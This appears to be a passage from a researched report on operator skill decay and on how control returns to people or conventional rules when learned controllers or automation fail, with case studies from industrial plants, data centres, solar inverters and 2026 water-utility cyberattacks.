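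The basic procedure had 13 steps, such as opening a valve, waiting until a tank held 200 litres and then opening the next valve. In the first experiment, the students followed this sequence. In the second, they followed it and then chose between two endings, depending on which of two temperatures crossed its limit. In the third, they had to watch a tank and adjust other equipment while carrying out the main sequence. They had three or four minutes for the whole start-up.

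A week later, a quarter of the students in each experiment practised the start-up four times with the manual available. Another quarter did it once as a test, after reading that a small town's water supply depended on them and that they had only one chance. Another group did exercises at a computer, such as putting the steps in order and finding errors in a sequence. Each refresher took about half an hour. The remaining students had no refresher.

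All of them started the plant again two weeks after the training. The table shows the average amount of purified gas each group produced on the first attempt, followed by its mistakes as a percentage of all possible mistakes.

| Refresher | Fixed sequence | Sequence with two endings | Two tasks at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 207 litres, 26% | 106 litres, 35% | 294 litres, 35% |
| Test | 135 litres, 39% | 160 litres, 60% | 159 litres, 48% |
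| Computer exercises | 113 litres, 42% | 1 litre, 60% | 157 litres, 43% |
| None | 83 litres, 53% | 19 litres, 67% | 44 litres, 64% |

The students without a refresher had produced 337, 396 and 490 litres at the end of training, so they lost between three-quarters and 95% of their output in two weeks. This drop exaggerates the forgetting, because Frank and Kluge compared the best of four attempts after training with a single attempt later. Output also depends on starting the plant before time runs out, so a few mistakes can reduce it to zero. Mistakes are a fairer measure, and they still rose from 11% to 53% with the fixed sequence.

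The choice of refresher made a considerable difference to both output and mistakes. Frank and Kluge report the effect as partial eta squared, which is the variation between groups as a share of that variation plus the variation left unexplained. In the three experiments, the values were 0.13, 0.18 and 0.35 for output, and 0.18, 0.16 and 0.18 for mistakes. Values above 0.14 are conventionally considered large.

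The practice group made the fewest mistakes in all three experiments, but the difference from the test group was statistically significant only in the second. The difference in output was significant only in the third. The practice group also had an advantage, because it did four start-ups and the test group did one. A single test might help more per start-up. Students who rehearsed the steps on a computer in the second experiment did worst, producing almost nothing when they had to run the plant.

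These students were beginners who had known the task for two hours, and experienced operators would forget more slowly. The experiments are most relevant to the many fallback procedures that operators learn in one training session and then never use.

### Airline pilots without their computers

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, studied 16 airline pilots who had flown an average of almost 18,000 hours, mostly in highly automated aircraft. The pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with different parts of the automation switched off.

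The 16 pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact. They almost always stayed on course during the arrival and approach without the autopilot, although only two said they practised even occasionally with all the flying aids off. They had more trouble with speed, especially during the busy climb after an abandoned landing. In one of the two manual modes, they were more than 10 knots off 12 of the 32 speed targets in that climb.

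The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate without the flight computer, which normally tracks the aircraft's position and moves on to each new leg of the route. All had learned the older method in training, but none still practised it. They could operate the equipment, but several lost track of where they were or what came next. Seven misjudged when to abandon the landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the minimum permitted height. Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error of this kind.

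Casner and colleagues also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the warnings. When one altimeter gave false readings, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but 12 still followed it until they were more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. Those 12 included all five pilots who did not check the working altimeters in view and seven of the 11 who did. Operators would face a similar problem if the steam-heated vessel's gauge disagreed with the control-room screen. After noticing the discrepancy, they would still have to decide which reading to believe and act on it.

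Pilots who said they practised puzzling instrument readings in their regular training handled these failures no better than other pilots. Casner and colleagues suggest that airlines may rehearse only a few familiar faults. If so, practice at recognising a stuck valve would do little to help an operator facing a false sensor reading.

The pilots were also asked about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Those whose thoughts more often strayed from the flight tended to make more navigation errors (r = 0.56). This fits the idea that following the automation's work helps maintain cognitive skills, but weaker navigators may also just be more distractible. The study had no comparison group of pilots who had used less automation and no earlier scores for the same pilots, so it shows which skills were weak but gives only indirect evidence that automation weakened them.

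An older experiment, recounted by Casner and colleagues, supports the same division. In 1971, researchers trained pilots to fly on instruments and tested them after four months without flying. Their control of the aircraft had held up well, but they had lost much of their ability to remember procedures, do mental calculations and recognise abnormal situations. Similarly, flying rules let pilots go almost two years without flying and still fly alone by sight, but the limit for flying on instruments is six months.

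### Doctors who use AI on some days only

The best-known evidence involving a trained AI system comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works.

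*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) used records from four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021. Afterwards, the system switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, they found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the system was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after, a difference of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

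This observational study used existing records and did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without the system, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed to the result. The largest known change was in workload. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have spent less time on each inspection, but the records don't include inspection times.

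Patients in the later period were also slightly younger, which lowers the expected detection rate, and more of them were men, which raises it. After adjusting for both, Budzyń and colleagues still found a 31% fall in the odds of detection. The two centres with the highest initial rates had the largest falls, a pattern that chance alone tends to produce when the first period is unusually good. The detection rate with AI, 25.3%, was also below the original rate without it. A general change in patients or workload would lower both rates, but so would a loss of skill that the AI only partly made up for.

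Even if the decline is real, disuse is an unlikely cause. After the system arrived, the doctors still did 47% of the recorded examinations without it, and the decline appeared within about three months. A change in attention is more plausible, since doctors who get used to a marker on the screen may search less actively on days when none appears. This would resemble the complacency seen in experiments on automation more than forgetting.

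van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the study with the same title, recommend scheduled periods of work with the AI off. They also want hospitals to record performance with and without it separately. The second suggestion is the stronger one, because the Polish doctors already worked without AI on many days, and if the decline is real this did not prevent it. In a reply to this and other letters, Budzyń and colleagues describe their own work as "hypothesis-generating".

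A prospective trial from Norway found no lasting decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. For the six experienced doctors, the rates in the three phases were 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%.

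The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Pedersen and colleagues tested doctors after the AI had been permanently removed, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. A habit of waiting for the AI's marker could fade once the marker stops appearing. The studies also measured different outcomes. The Norwegian measure excludes the smallest polyps, and in Poland the average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change either. The Norwegian result is also compatible with a moderate decline. For experienced doctors, the confidence interval for the change in the odds of detection runs from a 24% fall to a 12% rise, and the lower end would mean a detection rate of about 23%.

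However, timing cannot be the whole explanation. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Kudo, Ide and colleagues followed a Japanese hospital that installed AI in half of its examination rooms, so work with and without AI continued side by side for three years. Detection without AI did not decline, but doctors may have improved with experience over that time, which could hide a small loss. Together, the studies make a large and general loss of skill unlikely, but a temporary drop in attention is still possible.

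All three systems only pointed things out, and the doctors still handled the instrument themselves. A learned controller that operates valves also takes over the handling, so its operators lose hands-on practice that these doctors kept.

### Operators who never learned manual control

Refresher training restores skills that a person once had. Casner and colleagues warn that their advice assumes pilots mastered hand-flying at the start, and may no longer hold if airlines reduce that part of the training. An operator hired after the learned controller was installed may have no manual skill to restore. At the ENEOS distillation column, for example, a new operator has far less opportunity to learn how the column responds than the operators who used to set its valves by hand.

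Staff turnover erodes manual experience slowly, so the loss is easy to overlook. Suppose that all of a plant's operators have run it by hand, that 8% are replaced each year, that all are equally likely to leave, and that no newcomer learns manual control. After 10 years, 0.92¹⁰ or 43% of the operators would have manual experience. If shifts of five people form at random, about 1 in 17 would have nobody with that experience. After 15 years, it would be almost 1 in 5. The real figures would probably be worse, because the most experienced operators are usually the closest to retirement.

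Working alongside a good automatic system doesn't seem to build the missing manual skill. The Norwegian trial included seven less experienced doctors, whose detection rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% while they used AI. After its removal the rate was 36.3%, but the patients in that phase were older, and after adjustment the odds of detection were practically the same as at the start. Three of the seven did only 14 to 25 examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest lasting benefit. These doctors had also done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial, so they started with more manual experience than an operator who has only ever supervised a learned controller.

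Earlier automation had already moved operators away from the equipment. Kluge, Nazir and Manca describe in *Advanced Applications in Process Control and Training Needs* how control loops once ran directly in the field or from small local control rooms. Someone who has worked only in a central control room may know what a vessel's steam valve does without knowing where its handwheel is.

New operators therefore need full initial training in manual control and must meet a set standard before they work a shift. Shift planning can also help. A chemical plant operator quoted in the 2022 review said that supervisors should plan their staff so that everyone does everything regularly, but that people still lose knowledge during long absences. Experienced staff can also record what they know about the plant before they leave, but their notes will describe how it ran before the learned controller changed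 its usual operating point.

According to the 2022 review, periodic refresher training is compulsory in aviation, nuclear power and shipping but not in some other high-risk industries. *What should I do now?* reports that the chemical industry has no comparable standard. In one of its two field experiments, 24 trainee chemical technicians rehearsed emergencies in virtual reality, and afterwards they made fewer errors and responded faster. The group was small, but the result shows that a simulator can help people who are still learning the job.

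### How often to practise, and how

The best-supported advice is to practise the task itself. In Frank and Kluge's experiments, operating the simulated plant generally protected performance better than exercises about it. A written exam can miss a decline in practical skill. In *Effect of repeat refresher courses on neonatal resuscitation skill decay*, students who returned for a second refresher after two months had higher knowledge scores than at the first (17.6, up from 16.6) and started ventilation sooner, but their practical examination score had dropped from 16.3 to 14.8.

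Procedures and diagnosis need practice more often than hand control does. Trainers should vary the faults in diagnosis practice and include instruments that give believable but false readings, since rehearsing a few familiar failures did not seem to help Casner's pilots. Operators who can still choose when to isolate a plant should run through the takeover on a simulator first, because even one attempt can restore much of their speed.

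These studies do not support a single interval for refresher training. Beginners forgot a new start-up procedure within two weeks, resuscitation students' skills had declined after two months, and pilots had lost cognitive skills after four months. People with years of manual experience will probably retain their skills longer, but none of these experiments compared refresher intervals among experienced plant operators.

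The right interval between practice sessions also depends on how much time is available. With the nearly full tank, the response took 40 of the available 48 minutes, and the operators' part took 25 of those 40 minutes. If lack of practice made their part take 50% longer, the total would be 52.5 minutes and the tank would overflow. With the emptier tank, the same delay would hardly matter. Operators of the full tank therefore need to practise before they have slowed by about a third, and each plant has to find out how many months it takes them to slow that much.

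Managers can measure how manual skill fades by recording every manual session, in the plant or on a simulator: who took part, how long it had been since their last session, how long the takeover took and what went wrong. They should keep separate records for people who once ran the plant by hand and people who never did. After a year or two, they could see from the records how quickly each group slows down.

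## Fallback in plants that run learned controllers

Records of manual sessions would be especially useful at ENEOS Materials, where operators used to set two valves on a distillation column by hand and a learned controller has set them since 2022. Nearly all the published information about the column comes from ENEOS or Yokogawa, which supplied the controller. Google's account of a similar arrangement for cooling its data centres is also a company statement. Research papers give fuller accounts of tests in two large buildings and a factory heating network. All these sources explain how control is supposed to return to people or conventional rules, but they contain very little about how well that return worked.

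### The two valves at Yokkaichi

The column at ENEOS's Yokkaichi plant separates butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, from substances that boil at nearly the same temperature. The liquid in the column has to stay at a steady level, and the heat should come from as much waste heat and as little fresh steam as possible. These aims conflict, and a sudden change in the weather can disrupt both. Engineers had tried and failed to automate the two valves with PID loops and advanced process control, so operators were adjusting them about every 15 minutes. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS, said in a talk that the company chose the column because conventional control had failed there, and that it did not want to replace conventional control where it already worked. Control Global reported the talk in an article that Yokogawa sponsored.

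The controller learned on a simulator of the plant. For the next six months it only recommended valve settings, and operators typed the ones they accepted into the distributed control system (DCS). Operators were still setting the valves themselves, so they could have withdrawn the controller at this stage by ignoring its advice. The published accounts don't include the number of recommendations operators rejected, which would have been a useful early measure of how often they disagreed with the controller.

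From 17 January to 21 February 2022, the controller moved the valves directly. According to Sakura, it ran for those 35 days with no manual takeover and no product that failed its specification. Yokogawa (2022), a company statement, says the plant kept its existing interlocks, which are automatic rules that block unsafe actions. It also says the plant had planned how to respond if the AI system malfunctioned, but it does not describe those responses.

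The test resumed after a maintenance shutdown and continued for most of a year. ENEOS then formally adopted the controller, according to Yokogawa (2023), another company statement. It reports that control remained stable through outdoor temperature changes of about 40 °C and that steam use was 40% lower than under manual control. In 2026 Sakura said the controller had been in routine use for more than four years without "model-related problems".

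A run without takeovers is evidence about the controller but doesn't test the fallback, because nobody used it. It is also weaker evidence of reliability than it sounds. If takeovers happen at random at a constant rate, seeing none in 35 days is still compatible, at the 95% level, with one every 12 days on average. Four years without a takeover would rule out anything more frequent than about one every 16 months. But Sakura's claim about the four years excludes crashed servers, broken links and failed sensors, any of which could have returned the valves to an operator's control.

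### What "normal DCS operation" means there

An ENEOS employee told Yokogawa that if things went wrong, "we can simply stop the AI and go back to normal DCS operation". Normal operation has to mean remote manual control for the two valves, because no automatic loop had ever managed them, and presumably means conventional control for the rest of the column.

An employee in the same case study also says that "a human cannot operate two valves at the same time". Operators did run both valves for years, so the remark probably means that they adjusted one valve at a time and could not coordinate the two continuously, as the controller does. Manual control is therefore a working fallback, but it performs worse than the controller. If the controller uses 40% less steam, returning to manual control would raise the steam used for this task by about two-thirds. The plant needs to have that extra steam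 available. If engineers have since allocated it to another unit, operators could run short of heat while they are relearning the valves.

The old routine also indicates roughly how long operators have to take over. If they adjusted the valves every 15 minutes, the column could normally go about that long without attention, although they had to step in more often when something disturbed it. That is enough time to bring a second person to the control room, but Bainbridge's manual operators spent 15 to 30 minutes getting to know the state of their plant before a shift.

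The controller makes a round of adjustments every 15 minutes, so it has taken over about 35,000 rounds a year that used to give operators practice. Yokogawa's 2023 statement lists the end of manual inputs as a benefit because it reduces workload and human error. In the same statement, an ENEOS executive names the retirement of experienced staff as one of the industry's problems and welcomes the controller partly for that reason. Both points are reasonable, but a plant loses its manual experience as experienced staff retire and the remaining operators stop making adjustments. None of these accounts mentions drills in manual control. Employees say they learn new techniques by watching the controller, but the experiments on automation suggest that people learn less by watching than by doing.

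As a second fallback, ENEOS staff say they can go straight back to the current model if the new one they are developing doesn't work. It is less clear how much the current model has changed. The 2023 statement says that the same model could stay in use after modifications to the plant, while the later case study says that a new, more stable version started in April 2022, after the shutdown. Both may be true if the old model would still have worked and engineers improved it anyway. But then the claim that the original model still worked after the modifications is based on less experience than the statement implies.

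### The operators who phoned

During the 35-day run, operators phoned an ENEOS colleague several times to ask whether it was all right to stop the AI. The colleague told Yokogawa that the operators were nervous because it was doing things with the valves that they had not thought of. The run continued without a takeover, so the controller evidently stayed on after the calls.

The calls are reassuring in one respect, because people who have stopped paying attention don't make them. But the operators apparently did not feel free to act on their doubts. A call uses some of the 15 minutes available, and it may go unanswered at three in the morning or during an attack that has disabled the telephones. The test may have added pressure, since stopping the controller would have ended an unbroken run that both companies wanted.

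As Bainbridge warned, the operators could judge the controller only by its results, and a bad valve setting may take several minutes to show up in the level. A shift operator should therefore be able to stop the controller without asking anyone, and managers should treat an unnecessary stop as a minor loss. At Yokkaichi, such a stop would have used some extra steam and returned operators to their old work for an hour or two.

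Yokogawa has since used the same method at a larger plant. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone* describes several learned controllers that work together to run the acid gas removal unit at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Yokogawa connected them to the plant's existing control system to keep its safety functions. The reported results are 10–15% less steam and amine, the liquid that absorbs the gases, and about 5% less electricity (Cook, 2025). If operators withdraw one of the controllers, the others have to work alongside a person or a PID loop that behaves differently from the controller they trained with, a problem that does not arise with the single controller at Yokkaichi. It may be safer to withdraw them all.

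### Google's data centres

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018), a company statement, described a learned controller that ran in the cloud. Every five minutes, the controller took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how different actions would affect energy use, and chose an action that met its safety constraints. The data centre's local control system checked the action against its own constraints before carrying it out.

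If Google's AI violated the safety constraints, control passed automatically and smoothly to a "neutral state". Operators could also leave AI control at any time, and on-site rules that did not depend on the cloud connection would take over. Google also kept the controller within a narrower range than it might have, and accepted smaller savings as a result.

Gamble and Gao report that savings grew from 12% to about 30% in nine months. They do not define the neutral state or say how many failovers occurred. The neutral state could be the last safe settings, a fixed set of cautious settings, or the on-site rules, and these would behave very differently on a hot afternoon.

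It is unclear whether the system still runs. The highlights of Google's *2026 Environmental Report* (2026) cover clean energy, waste and water but do not mention AI-run cooling. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026), from a research and advisory group for data-centre operators, still treats Google's 2016 claim of up to 40% less cooling energy as the industry's best-known benchmark, but warns that such figures are not always comparable. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count the system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because Google may have used a form of predictive control. The system's successor, described below, came partly from the same company, and its developers call the two algorithms similar. The exact method matters little for the fallback, because the controller learned from data either way.

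### Two buildings that changed controllers every day

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports tests of a learned controller by DeepMind, Google and Trane, a maker of building equipment. The tests took place at a university campus's cooling plant and in a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes the controller chose values for 12 quantities, including water temperatures, flows, and the number of pumps and cooling towers in use. When it was off, conventional rules called the Sequence of Operations determined these values.

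The paper sets out who could switch what:

- The conventional rules were in charge by default, and the learned controller's recommendations took effect only after the operator of the building management system had turned on a switch.
- Control went back to the conventional rules automatically if the learned controller violated a constraint by more than a tolerated amount, or if it produced no action at all.
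- Trane or the developers could also disable the learned controller by hand if its recommendations made them uncomfortable. Trane then had to turn the switch on again before it could return.

The manual restart prevents the two controllers from alternating every few minutes, and it gives someone a reason to find out what went wrong. The rules also make clear that discomfort is reason enough to stop, which might have helped the operators at Yokkaichi.

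Some withdrawals had little to do with danger and happened because no action satisfied all the limits on the learned controller, 59 on its actions and 24 on the resulting readings. Luo and colleagues traced this to conflicting limits, which they worked with Trane to relax. Facility managers had never had to write down their limits so exactly before. Adding limits for safety may therefore cause more fallbacks when nothing is wrong with the equipment. Luo and colleagues also mention finding faulty data after noticing that the controller had been "kicked out", so withdrawals did happen, but they don't say how many.

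The tests lasted three months at each site, with the two controllers running on alternate days. The learned controller used about 9% less energy on the campus and 13% less in the mixed-use building. Luo and colleagues excluded the two hours after every switch so that one controller's decisions wouldn't affect the other's results. That was right for measuring savings, but it removed the data needed to study fallback. If the controllers switched every day for 90 days, each site went from the learned controller to the conventional rules about 45 times, and the excluded data include about 90 hours of operation under the rules, starting from the conditions the learned controller left. Anyone who still has the records could work out how far temperatures drifted and how long they took to settle.

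The alternation also tested the conventional rules regularly, a benefit the paper does not discuss. Engineers had tuned these rules before the test began, and a fault in them would have appeared within a day or two, whereas a fault in a control loop left idle for years can go unnoticed. Alternating every day gives up half of the savings, but a plant could run on its conventional rules for one day a fortnight and lose only a fourteenth, which would reduce an average saving of 9% to about 8.4%.

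### A heating network where the fallback did better

*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned controller at a research factory in Darmstadt, Germany. The factory's heating network has a gas boiler, two engines that produce both heat and electricity, and hot-water storage tanks. Every three minutes, the controller decided which machines should run and at which of two preset temperatures. Its commands overrode conventional rules in the PLC. Conventional control still operated the pumps, valves and temperature loops below this level, and continued to do so when the learned controller was switched off.

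The PLC restored the conventional rules whenever the water in the middle of the buffer tank left a set range, which was 45 to 85 °C during production. Production needed water at 70 °C, so the fallback protected the network from extreme temperatures but would have let the supply become far too cool before it acted. A plant where continuous service matters needs a second trigger much closer to the target temperature. The learned controller resumed as soon as the temperature was back within the range. As described, the same limits applied to both disabling and resuming it, so control could have switched rapidly back and forth between the two controllers at 45 °C.

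In a 90-day simulation, the learned controller had an energy cost of 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with 8.8 for the rule-based controller. During three days on the real network, it was slightly more expensive, at 8.6 cents compared with 8.3. The supply temperature deviated from its target by 3.5 °C under the learned controller and 1.1 °C under the rules. The learned controller also used energy less efficiently, although it emitted slightly less carbon dioxide. The test was short and the starting conditions differed, but the results suggest that a fallback does not always mean worse control, and that operators here would have lost very little by staying with the rules.

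Lademann and colleagues kept scoring the learned controller after any intervention, because in normal operation it would resume control afterwards. Its results in this comparison may therefore include time when the rules were in control, and the paper does not say how much. A sudden fallback might also start with a cold second engine and an awkward amount of stored heat, because the learned controller never used that engine and kept switching the storage tank between charging and discharging.

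Other recent designs keep a fallback closer to the learned controller. In the hotel system of Ali and colleagues, the controller learns overnight from the day's records, and a new version replaces the old one if it scores well enough. Engineers can quickly restore the old version by copying a file, but both versions are on the same small computer, which also runs other programs. The system has not yet controlled a valve. *Real-world validation of safe reinforcement learning* (2024) describes a test of home energy management in which a safety layer around the learned controller can use a fallback policy known in advance to be safe. A fallback on the same computer as the learned controller fails if that computer fails, so the equipment outside needs its own response.

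### When the values stop arriving

Learned controllers that run on a separate computer send their values at intervals, so the equipment that receives them must be set up to respond when they stop. Engineers often have the controller also send a *heartbeat*, a number that changes in every cycle, because the setpoint may stay the same for hours even when the controller is working. If the heartbeat stops changing, the watchdog timer runs out and the fallback begins.

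The timer has to allow for an occasional late message, which leaves less time for the rest of the fallback. If the watchdog waits for three missed messages, it acts 9 minutes after the last good one for a controller like the one in Darmstadt, and 15 minutes after it for a controller that runs every five minutes. In the example of the nearly full tank, 15 minutes is all the time available for detection. An easy improvement is to send the heartbeat more often than the setpoints. A controller that updates its setpoints every five minutes can still send a heartbeat every ten seconds.

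A heartbeat shows only that the program sending it is running, and that program may be using old data. Luo and colleagues' controller filled short gaps in a sensor's readings with the last measurement it could find within a set period. This is sensible if one reading is late, but if the period is too long, the controller keeps basing decisions on out-of-date readings while its heartbeat still arrives on time. The age of the input data therefore needs a limit too.

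When the timer runs out, the loop *sheds* to a preset mode, such as the automatic or manual mode in the Rosemount manual. Foundation Fieldbus, the industrial standard that manual is based on, also lets engineers choose whether the loop returns to the outside computer automatically when the values resume. Automatic return is convenient if the link is unreliable, but manual return is safer if nobody knows why the values stopped, because an intruder may have restarted them.

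Shedding determines which controller acts, but the loop also needs a value to act on. It can hold the last value it received or revert to a default. Holding avoids a disturbance and is usually best for a short interruption, but the held value may become unsuitable if conditions change. A default can be safe in a wider range of conditions, but it usually performs worse and may cause a jump.

A fallback setpoint that works at first can later become unsafe. Luo and colleagues describe a chiller, the machine that cools the water, whose internal thermometer read 2 °F higher than the one in the main supply pipe. The learned controller compensated by giving the chiller a setpoint of 47 °F to get water at the upper limit of 45 °F (about 7 °C). If the controller failed and the chiller held 47 °F, the water would stay within the limit until a technician corrected the thermometer, and would then be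 2 °F above it. A default of 45 °F would be safe both before and after the repair, though the water would be slightly colder than necessary before it.

### Default limits for solar inverters

South Australia has a large working example of a default, with published figures. SA Power Networks, which runs the state's local grid, sends many homes a changing limit on how much solar power they may export. Its computers calculate the limits from estimates of load and generation, so this is not a learned controller. But the inverters, which convert the output of solar panels into the form of electricity the grid uses, face the same problem when the signal stops.

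SA Power Networks' *Flexible Exports for solar PV* (2023) reports a trial in which the export limit could vary from 1.5 to 10 kW per phase. Most homes have a single phase. The company recalculated the limit every 15 minutes during the day. When communication failed, an inverter fell back to 1.5 kW, or 15% of the highest limit. The current rules, in SA Power Networks' *Solar Flexible Exports*, set the lower limit at zero for some rural lines and a few other sites where the network has little spare capacity.

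The 1.5 kW figure comes from the company's modelling of how much the existing network could accept from each customer, on average, under fixed limits. The default is therefore meant to be safe even if every home loses the signal at once. Holding the last limit received would not be safe in that case, because congestion tends to come on mild, sunny days when all the panels in an area are exporting together. If the company's server failed on such a morning, every inverter would keep a limit that was too high for the afternoon. During the trial, holding the last limit would nearly always have been harmless, since South Australian devices received a limit of 10 kW or their full capacity 99.4% of the time.

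The table shows a hypothetical outage. A home could export a steady 8 kW from 9 a.m. to 3 p.m., but loses the signal at 9 a.m., when the limit is 10 kW. The network is congested between noon and 1 p.m., when the company would have lowered the limit to 3 kW.

| Response to the lost signal | Export given up | Export beyond what the network can take |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the last limit of 10 kW | None | 5 kWh |
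| Drop to 1.5 kW at once | 34 kWh | None |
| Hold for 30 minutes, then drop to 1.5 kW | 31 kWh | None |
| Follow a stored schedule that expects congestion an hour too early | 5 kWh | 5 kWh |

Holding the last limit for half an hour would prevent any loss in a 20-minute outage but makes little difference in a six-hour one. A stored schedule works well if the forecast behind it is good. AusNet, the trial's partner company in the state of Victoria, already prepared 24 hourly limits each night, and a device that stored them could keep following them without a connection. The severe default also had a commercial purpose, since it gave customers a reason to keep their internet connection working.

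A default that protects each street can still disturb the wider grid if many devices revert together. SA Power Networks (2025) had approved about 27,000 customers for flexible limits by October 2025. If each were exporting 5 kW when the central server failed, their fall to 1.5 kW would remove about 95 MW, or 6% of the state's average demand of 1.5 GW. The grid operator would have to replace that power. If the devices reverted at slightly different times, the drop would be more gradual. A similar problem can occur on a smaller scale in factories. If ten cooling units lose the same optimiser and all return to a high default flow, their pumps may start together and overload the supply.

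These inverters undergo a routine test involving the fallback value, which is rare among the systems in this section. Before a site can join the scheme, SA Power Networks runs an automated check that the device is online and correctly set up. As the inverter maker Fronius describes it to installers, the check confirms that the inverter keeps to its default limit and then sends it a test limit. The check can take up to 15 minutes, and the system must be exporting at least 500 W. If the default is 1.5 kW, an inverter exporting only 600 W would stay below it whether or not the limit worked, so the first step tests the limit only when there is enough sun for the inverter to exceed 1.5 kW. Passing that step also doesn't show that the inverter can detect a lost connection and switch to the default. Unplugging the router for half an hour would test both.

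### The figures that operators have not published

The main gap in the accounts from ENEOS, Google, Luo and colleagues, and Lademann and colleagues is that none includes a count of fallbacks, although Luo and colleagues clearly had some to report. More broadly, the review *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that evidence from deployments has not kept pace with the sophistication of the algorithms. Companies measure energy savings because savings help sell the product, but they have no such reason to list the times operators switched it off.

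A count of withdrawals would be easy to misread on its own. A low count could mean that the learned controller is reliable, that the trigger is set too far from the target, or that operators phone before withdrawing the controller and are talked out of it. Each withdrawal needs a recorded cause and a note of whether a person or a program acted. The total needs to be compared with the hours that the learned controller ran.

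The second gap concerns how the plant behaves after the transfer. The useful measurements are the valve positions or setpoints just before and after the switch, the largest deviation that followed, and the times until the plant settled and until the learned controller came back. Modern control systems already log most of these values, so many companies could compile them from existing records.

None of these operators has published results from deliberately switching off a learned controller to see how people cope. ENEOS would be a good place to start because it already has a baseline for comparison. According to Yokogawa's case study, the controller keeps the level within 5% of the target. On a quiet day, with engineers present, a shift crew could take over the two valves for a few hours, and ENEOS could record whether they kept the level within the same 5% and how much extra steam they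 used. Crews that include people hired since 2022 would be the most informative to test.

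## Records of plants run by hand after cyberattacks

No company has published a test in which a shift crew lost a learned controller without warning. The closest cases on record are cyberattacks in which crews at waterworks, factories and electricity companies suddenly lost conventional automation. These cases are comparable because the attackers disabled PLCs, servers and communication links that a plant would depend on after switching off a learned controller. None of the accounts mentions a learned controller.

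### Seven states in a week

On 26 and 27 July 2026, attackers interfered with control equipment at more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. By 30 July, utilities in at least seven states had reported such incidents, according to the FBI and EPA alert *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026). CISA later counted more than 100 systems targeted during July, as Abdullahi reports in *Hackers Target Over 100 U.S. Water Systems in a Single Month* (2026). By mid-August the US government had not officially named the attackers, although many officials and experts suspected Iran.

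Utilities had connected small Rockwell PLCs, the MicroLogix 1100 and 1400, directly to the internet. The attackers logged in, changed the devices' network addresses and set new passwords, after which operators could no longer monitor or control the equipment.

The physical effect depended on what each PLC did. If it only reported the level of a water tower, operators lost the reading but the pumps kept running. If it started a well pump whenever the tower ran low, the pump could stay off. Changing a PLC's address can also stop a pump, even if the pump's program is unchanged, because the PLC at the well may get the water level from another PLC at the tower. The FBI and EPA list the PLC's function, its model, and the utility's ability to switch to manual operation among the factors that determined the damage.

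Some utilities lost water pressure and some had flooding. Lost pressure is a health risk because untreated groundwater can seep into the pipes. Utilities then have to tell residents to boil their water until tests show that it is clean.

### Braham and its water tower

Braham, a town of about 1,700 people north of Minneapolis, had the most serious outage among the Minnesota towns that have come forward. On Monday morning a plant operator noticed that the water tower needed filling and the well wasn't working. "There was power — but there was no controls," Mayor Nate George told MPR News. The city asked residents to use less water, and for a time it could supply only what was already in the tower (Stengle and Tucker, 2026, *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town's water plant*).

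Published accounts disagree about the date of the attack, the length of the outage and the repair. WaterWorld's *Multiple Minnesota water utilities investigate coordinated cyberattack* dates the attack to 13 July. The city's notices, quoted in MPR News' *Officials in Minnesota cities say cyberattacks targeted water systems* (2026), appeared on Monday 27 July, which also fits the state's dates. The 13 July date is almost certainly a mistake, perhaps made because that day was also a Monday.

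MPR News' *Cyberattack targets Minnesota cities' water systems* (2026) puts the outage at an hour and a half, and WaterWorld puts it at nearly two hours. Carlson (2026), in *Cyberattacks highlight risks to Minnesota drinking water systems*, says only that the water was back by Monday night. The shorter figures probably count from when staff noticed the problem. Nobody has published when the well stopped.

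The disagreement about the repair matters more for fallback. McLaughlin's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (2026) reports that workers restored the flow by taking manual control of the pump. ASIS International's *OT Cybersecurity Experts Call for More Controls, Grants* (2026), relying on CBS News, reports that workers isolated the affected system, restored a backup and restarted the plant. Both could be true if one person ran the pump while another reloaded the controls. But manual control would show that Braham could pump water without its PLC, whereas a restored backup shows only that the town had a usable copy of the PLC's program. The city's published statements don't settle how workers restored the flow.

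In either case, the staff had plenty of time because the tower usually holds enough water for two days. If the well stopped at 12:30 a.m., when the attack reached Plymouth, and restarted at 11 a.m., the town would have used about 10.5 hours' worth of water, or 22% of a full tower. The tower was already due for a refill, so the margin was smaller than this suggests, but a slow response would still have been good enough.

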